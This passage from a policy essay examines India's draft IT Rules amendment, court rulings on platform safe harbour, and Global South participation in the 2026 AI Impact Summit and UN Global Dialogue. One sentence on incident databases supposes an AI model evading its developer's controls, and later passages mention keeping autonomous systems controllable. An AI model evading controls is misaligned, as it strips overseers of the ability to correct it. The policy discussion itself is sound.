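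Binding advisories could also help users. On 5 October the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a police order against a news company's Facebook page. Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports that the judge required the authorities to send users a copy of any takedown notice they send to a platform. The judge also held that a police officer must rank at least Deputy Inspector General to issue one. MeitY's advisory of 2 December on takedown notices gives similar protection, though Hindustan Times noted that it leaves out blocking orders under section 69A. Rule 3(4) would make that advisory enforceable too. CCG's objection would still apply, because the ministry could withdraw the safeguard by issuing another advisory.

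### The government's reply and the court rulings

The government presented the amendments as "clarificatory and procedural", which the Global Network Initiative (GNI) disputes in *GNI Raises Concerns Over India’s Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). (Kakkar sits on GNI's board, so its agreement with CCG is not fully independent.) On the government's view, platforms already have these duties and advisories only explain how to carry them out. The draft partly supports this view by requiring directions to be consistent with the Act and the Rules. The law firm JSA (2026) points out that a company could challenge in a High Court any direction that goes too far. But the company would risk its safe harbour while it waited for judgment, and a user can hardly challenge an unpublished document.

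CCG's main precedent is *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India*. Kamra, a comedian, challenged the 2023 fact-checking amendment, which let a government unit flag online information about the central government's business as fake, false or misleading. A platform that continued to host information the unit had flagged risked losing its safe harbour. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed about the amendment in January 2024, and a third then sided with the judge who wanted to strike it down. According to LawChakra, the court formally struck it down on 26 September. Kakkar had criticised the proposal in her chapter, arguing that the Constitution does not allow the government to restrict speech merely for being false and that the proposal bypassed the safeguards of section 69A.

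Sarkar and colleagues use the judgment to show that the government cannot create a substantive new duty for platforms just by attaching it to safe harbour. They also cite it on the need to lay rules before Parliament. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because the 2023 amendment restricted a category of speech and made the government the judge of claims about itself, while Rule 3(4) restricts no speech until the ministry issues an advisory. A court might therefore prefer to wait and review the advisory. CCG overstates another Bombay case, from 2021, when it says the court held part of the IT Rules to be *ultra vires*. The court issued an interim order suspending the provisions until a full hearing.

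The submission does not discuss the most important contrary ruling, which the Karnataka High Court gave in September 2025. The ruling concerned the second of two routes for official takedowns described in Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Under section 69A, the central government can block content on specified grounds. Under section 79, government agencies can notify a platform of unlawful content, and many now do so through Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal. According to Human Rights Watch, the Internet Freedom Foundation complains that this second route has no hearings, committee review or public disclosure. X Corp, which runs X (formerly Twitter), asked the court to stop officials from using section 79 this way.

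The court refused, holding that *Shreya Singhal* had dealt with the 2011 rules and did not control the interpretation of the 2021 ones. It also held that X, a foreign company, could not claim the right to free speech, which Article 19 gives to citizens. X appealed. If other courts adopt this reasoning, CCG's third argument becomes much weaker. The reasoning is questionable, though, because the Supreme Court in *Shreya Singhal* interpreted section 79 as well as the 2011 rules, and Parliament has not changed that section since.

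The Karnataka ruling is less of a problem for CCG's first argument, because X's case was about notices that identify particular posts, and the judge did not have to decide whether a ministry can turn general advice into a legal duty. Neither the Bombay nor the Karnataka decision binds High Courts in other states, so a challenge to Rule 3(4) could succeed in one state and fail in another until the Supreme Court ruled on the question.

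### What became of the proposal

MeitY does not appear to have brought Rule 3(4) into force by early December 2026. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported that by November officials wanted to go further and end automatic safe harbour for any social media platform that uses algorithms to rank, promote or suppress posts. Only messaging services that do not interfere with content would keep it. The discussions were at an early stage.

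The officials' reasoning is close to Kakkar's. One told the newspaper that such a platform is "no longer just a pipeline". But they would increase platforms' liability, which she expects to make companies delete too much. Almost every large social network ranks posts, so nearly all of them could be sued over what their users write. Officials were also considering advance notice of major product changes, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* (2026). That is closer to the disclosure she recommends.

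Ending safe harbour in this way would require Parliament to amend the Act. If it did, CCG's objection that the ministry is exceeding its powers would no longer apply, and critics would have to argue that the law itself violates the Constitution or is bad policy.

### Who would enforce transparency?

The disclosure duties Kakkar proposes need someone to enforce them, and India has no independent regulator for social media. MeitY is the obvious candidate, but CCG wants to limit its discretion. If the ministry received detailed information about ranking systems, it could use it to press companies to demote its critics.

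Kakkar sees this difficulty most clearly when she discusses who should approve researchers' requests for data. Platforms have an interest in refusing, and governments may want to use platforms for political purposes, including spreading misinformation. An independent panel of academics and experts seems best to her, but she notes that such people are already overworked in the Global South, and she leaves the question open. For audits, she tentatively suggests a jointly chosen committee drawn from regulators, civil society and technical experts, but she doesn't say who would pay it or what it could do if a company refused to cooperate.

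Parliament could reduce the danger by separating the power to demand information from the power to remove content. An independent body could set the format of disclosures, inspect ranking systems and fine companies that withhold data, but have no authority over individual posts. The Act would list what platforms must disclose, so the ministry could not add requirements by advisory. This arrangement would fit both Kakkar's chapter and CCG's submission, though neither sets it out. The body's independence would depend on who appointed and funded it, and a small body would struggle to recruit engineers who could examine Meta's or Google's systems.

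The government would also have to disclose more about its own conduct. Kakkar lists transparency by regulators among the elements of foreign laws but does not develop the idea. Surya and Usmani report that a freedom of information request about notices sent through Sahyog went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to similar questions put to the Delhi police. Without this information, the public could not tell how much content platforms remove at the government's request, even if the platforms published everything about their algorithms.

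## The Global South at the AI summits and the United Nations

Kakkar's international work is about who decides what global AI agreements contain. She and her co-authors want people from the Global South, including people outside government, to help set agendas and draft texts. The AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, gave them a chance to press for this. Civil society groups and academics had more opportunities to take part than at earlier summits, but Kakkar and her colleagues found little connection between the discussions these groups joined and governments' decisions.

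The Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in South Korea and France. The early meetings focused on the risks of the most advanced models. India was the first host from the Global South, and it organised its summit around "People, Planet and Progress".

### What Kakkar asked of India

Kakkar and Shashank Mohan, CCG's associate director, published their requests in a Hindustan Times article, *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance* (2026), the day before the leaders' meetings began. They wanted the summit's outcomes to stress multilingual datasets that are open, interoperable and based on local realities. Otherwise, they argued, AI systems would erase centuries of indigenous knowledge and craft. India already had Bhashini, a multilingual AI platform, and AI Kosh, a repository of datasets,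 which it could show other countries as existing examples.

They also asked India to offer frameworks covering dignity, fair pay and the transfer of skills for the gig workers who label training data and moderate content, mostly without the benefits of formal employment. India would struggle to do this alone, because companies can move labelling work to a country with cheaper labour, so an international meeting is a sensible place to raise it.

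Mohan and Kakkar wanted data centres to run on renewable energy and to use cooling that does not take water from local communities. They also wanted fair access to rare earth materials for countries unwilling to join a geopolitical bloc, an aim far beyond what a summit declaration could achieve.

Their last concern was accountability. Companies in rich countries often release systems in the Global South without training or testing them for the people who will use them, a problem Kakkar had raised about India in 2020. She and Mohan asked for transparency, redress when systems cause harm, and "specific mechanisms" to bring the views of vulnerable communities into AI design. Their newspaper article appeared on the eve of the meeting and was unlikely to change the declaration, but CCG and GNI had also been lobbying Indian officials since March 2025.

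### Existential risk and present harms

Kakkar's article with Mohan does not mention existential risk, the danger that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Her position on it must be inferred from other texts she contributed to. The most precise of these is *Insights Document*, a summary of MAP-AI's pre-summit discussions written by Shivani Mago and Shreya Tewari and edited by Kakkar and three others. It says that a "narrow or disproportionate focus" on existential or other long-term risks "needs to be complemented by" efforts to monitor and address more immediate harms, above all in the Global South.

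Mago and Tewari suggest that understanding today's inequalities can inform strategies for longer-term dangers. They do not deny that existential risks are real, estimate how likely they are, or ask governments to stop working on them.

Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* goes much further, complaining that regulators waste energy on "science fiction risks that will never materialize". CCG and GNI came somewhat closer to that view in a written submission to the United Nations in May 2026. They asked the UN to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and to prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy (Centre for Communication Governance, 2026). "Move beyond" could mean adding to the list of risks or turning away from it. The submission has no named author, so *Insights Document* is better evidence of what Kakkar herself accepts.

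Some measures support both kinds of work. A database of AI incidents, for example, could record both a welfare system that wrongly refuses food and a model that evades its developer's controls. Other problems have less in common. Knowing how caste discrimination enters a dataset is of little use to a regulator trying to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. Poor countries also have a stake in the frontier risks, since an epidemic would probably do the most damage where hospitals are weakest. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) lists competing definitions of safety among the obstacles to international agreement, and MAP-AI's own texts contain at least two such definitions.

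### MAP-AI's meetings

MAP-AI held seven meetings on four continents before the summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*. Four were in Europe (two in Barcelona and one each in Oslo and Geneva), and the others were in Buenos Aires, Cape Town and New Delhi. The Indian government accredited four of the seven meetings.

The project held two more meetings in Delhi. On 16 February about 300 people from universities, civil society and similar groups met without governments or companies to share research and prepare for the summit. The next day more than 400 people from over 55 countries attended a public meeting, which the government recognised as an official satellite event. They discussed how to divide responsibility for AI among governments, companies and others, how to make systems safe, and what infrastructure poorer countries need. According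 to GNI, 40% of the participants came from civil society, 13% from governments and 10% from industry.

MAP-AI supported the travel of about 50 experts, most of them from the Global South. Even so, by GNI's figures, about 71 participants came from North America, 56 from Africa and 21 from Latin America. Distance and money limit who can take part, even at an event designed to correct the imbalance. The sponsors included Google, Amazon and Airbnb as well as foundations, so the project relied partly on the industry whose prominence at summits the project's leaders criticise.

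### What the declaration contained

Governments adopted a non-binding declaration with seven pillars: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, human capital, and resilient and efficient systems. In the preamble, the signatories call for more international cooperation and "multistakeholder engagement" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

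Sources differ on how many countries signed the New Delhi Declaration. It had 88 signatories when the summit closed on 21 February, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's IT minister said that these were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. The best count for that date is therefore 89 countries and two organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) also has 89 countries, but mentions only one organisation, the European Union.

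The declaration came closest to meeting Mohan and Kakkar's requests for access to AI resources and support for locally relevant innovation. Separate voluntary commitments by companies also covered multilingual AI, and GNI says MAP-AI helped shape these commitments through two of the government's expert groups. The pillar on efficient systems overlaps with their environmental request, but a data centre can become more efficient and still take water that a nearby village needs. The heading closest to their point about data-labelling workers is human capital, but that term usually refers to skills and training, while these workers' main problems are pay and insecure contracts.

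Accountability was the largest gap. Kakkar and her co-authors concluded a month later that the declaration fell short on human rights and included no way to track whether anyone kept the voluntary promises.

### The four faults

Kakkar, Mohan, and GNI's two senior managers, Elonnai Hickok and Jason Pielemeier, published that assessment in Tech Policy Press on 17 March. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) credit India with opening the summit to the public, accrediting civil society sessions and moving the discussion towards the needs of the Global South, but write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". For example, the organisers did not allow civil society to attend on the day of the Prime Minister's speech.

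They trace the problem to four faults in how governments run the summits. One is that the series lacks a governing framework. It has no secretariat and no public procedure for choosing hosts or setting a multi-year agenda. Switzerland's role as host in 2027 was confirmed only in Delhi. The United Arab Emirates had said it would co-host that summit and hold the next one, but this was still unconfirmed in March. A small organisation in Nairobi or Dhaka can hardly raise money to attend a meeting without knowing where or when it will be.

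Nobody is responsible for checking what happened to earlier promises either. A government can announce a commitment at one summit and leave it out at the next without having to explain why. Hickok and colleagues warn that such commitments may become "performative".

Hosts also have no standard way to collect outside contributions, combine them and pass them to the people drafting the outcome. Much of the engagement therefore happens at the last minute, which favours well-staffed organisations.

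On limited engagement, the paper warns that attention to the Global South may fade once the meetings move to Switzerland, and that fewer people from poorer countries may be able to attend. Civil society groups receive more invitations to speak on panels but still have almost no part in setting agendas or making decisions.

The diagnosis is convincing about the structure of the summits, but the evidence on influence is weaker. Exclusion from a speech shows who had status at the event, but it is poor evidence of who influenced the declaration. Comparing the submissions with successive drafts would be much better evidence. The multilingual commitments also suggest that some influence was possible, at least through expert groups and on a subject that companies and the Indian government already favoured.

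### The remedies

The authors' main remedy is "mingled tracks", in which officials, companies and civil society deliberate together instead of holding separate events. They refer readers to a longer brief, the Global Network Initiative (GNI)'s *From Delhi to Geneva*, for practical steps. CCG and GNI recommend regular consultations on a published timetable, some of them at events that activists and researchers already attend, such as the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa. Organisers would publish the submissions they receive and explain how these affected the result. They would also help with visas and travel, and review old commitments before announcing new ones.

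Any host could do several of these things alone and at little cost. To publish submissions, for example, a host needs only a website and someone to maintain it. Setting up a permanent way to choose hosts and coordinate agendas is harder, because governments would have to agree to limit their own freedom, and a host government may value a summit partly because it controls the programme.

CCG and GNI also suggest working groups or steering committees to help develop agendas and draft outcomes. France tried both in 2025, and Hickok and colleagues describe their effect as "variable". A committee needs some definite power, such as a right to propose text and receive a written reply, and a fair way to choose its members. CCG's submission to the UN proposes quotas for civil society and academic organisations, but does not explain who would pick the people to fill them.

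### The first UN Global Dialogue

The UN offered a more permanent setting than the summits. Its General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in May 2027. A separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies evidence. The General Assembly also listed human rights among the subjects to discuss, which gave MAP-AI a mandate it could cite.

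Kakkar and three others drafted MAP-AI's *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026) in March. They proposed a track within the Dialogue for the Global Majority (their term for much the same countries as the Global South), and working groups to prepare proposals between the two meetings. They also called for a moratorium on uses of AI that violate international human rights law. International law already forbids many of these uses, so a moratorium would add little unless governments agreed on a list of them or on someone to judge disputed cases.

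The written submission in May was more detailed. It asked for dedicated money to build AI expertise in poorer countries, and for translations beyond the UN's six official languages, which about three billion people do not speak. It also proposed requiring AI companies to report their environmental impact. GNI's membership, which includes large technology companies, endorsed the submission as a whole.

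The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. Estonia's ambassador, one of the two co-chairs, put attendance at 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The co-chairs' later summary lists more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

In an article three weeks after the meeting, Hickok, Kakkar and colleagues named its inclusivity and its focus on human rights as two major successes. They also found a "glaring lack of clarity" about what the Dialogue was for and how it related to the AI summits. They added that most AI governance processes were still occupied with "awareness-raising and hand-wringing".

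People who attended MAP-AI's own session in Geneva on 8 July were less satisfied. Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) records that several civil society organisations had found no chance to engage, and that participants described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". The group on human rights welcomed having the subject on the agenda but thought the discussion was weaker than it should have been. El Salvador's ambassador, the other co-chair, acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers.

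The same session produced more specific ideas than the moratorium. One group suggested that governments start with a short list of prohibited uses, such as making child sexual exploitation material, and find signatories within a year. It also wanted developers to have a duty to keep increasingly autonomous systems controllable. These were participants' suggestions, which Kakkar has not necessarily adopted. In September, MAP-AI began recruiting members for its own policy working groups, according to Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI governance (MAP-AI)*.

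### Does taking part lend summits legitimacy?

The March article could support a harsher conclusion than its own, namely that civil society groups should stay away from the summits until governments offer them real influence. A host that invites hundreds of organisations and ignores their advice still benefits, because it can truthfully advertise how many took part. Hickok and colleagues come close to this point when they write that the lack of follow-up raises "fundamental questions" about whether taking part achieves anything, but they recommend reforming the summits rather than leaving them.

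The usual reply is that legitimate and effective decisions require inclusive participation. Access Now, GNI and other signatories make this argument in a joint letter to the UN co-chairs, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue*. This does not fully answer the objection, because if participation makes decisions legitimate, the appearance of participation can make a poor decision look legitimate.

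Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co-Chairs* (2026) offers a better reply. It quotes governments' commitment in the UN's Global Digital Compact to "meaningful participation of all stakeholders". Groups that attend can hold governments to that promise and report when they break it. Kakkar and her co-authors did something similar by publishing their criticism within a month of the Delhi summit. If these groups stayed away, companies would also attend without their critics present, and smaller organisations would lose the contacts they make at such events.

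Still, a group that will always attend has little to bargain with. Neither the March article nor the brief gives a condition under which MAP-AI would refuse to take part. Refusal might be especially risky for CCG, since GNI describes the centre's relationship with the Indian government as one of the project's assets. MAP-AI could instead publish a short list of requests beforehand, attend, and decline to endorse an outcome that doesn't address them.

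### Does wider participation slow or weaken agreement?

The Delhi declaration does not clearly show that broad participation weakens agreements. The United States and China both endorsed it, but it is not binding. It may have won wide support because it requires little, since the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. But civil society can hardly have weakened the Delhi declaration if, as Kakkar argues, it had so little influence on it. A smaller group of governments, made up of 28 countries and the European Union, also produced a non-binding text at Bletchley Park.

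Delay is the more serious worry, because a year of regional consultations could widen the gap between what AI can do and how well anyone manages its risks. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the scientific panel and speakers in Geneva saw this gap growing. At MAP-AI's Geneva session, participants who discussed a permanent international body called speed "the critical challenge", because countries must eventually carry out any agreement through their own laws.

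NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is to aim the whole process at one global roadmap, so that broad discussion has to end in a text. CCG's submission similarly asks for a published first draft that outsiders can comment on line by line. The submission would also let countries keep their own laws and recognise each other's categories, so that what one calls "high-risk" and another "sensitive" could be treated similarly. That is easier to negotiate than a single global rulebook, though it leaves weak national laws as they are.

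MAP-AI often holds up internet governance as a model. At the NETmundial meeting in São Paulo in 2014, governments, companies, engineers and activists completed a joint statement on internet governance in two days, working from a draft that had already been open for public comment, so wide participation need not be slow. But the statement was not binding, and India was among the governments that withheld their support at the time.

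Consultation on that scale would not work in an emergency. Governments would need to know in advance who could order a company to withdraw a dangerous model that was already in use. In their July article, Hickok and colleagues suggest studying which emergency powers, such as mandatory safety pauses, states should have and what checks would prevent their abuse. Those rules could go through a long public process if it finished before anyone needed to use them.
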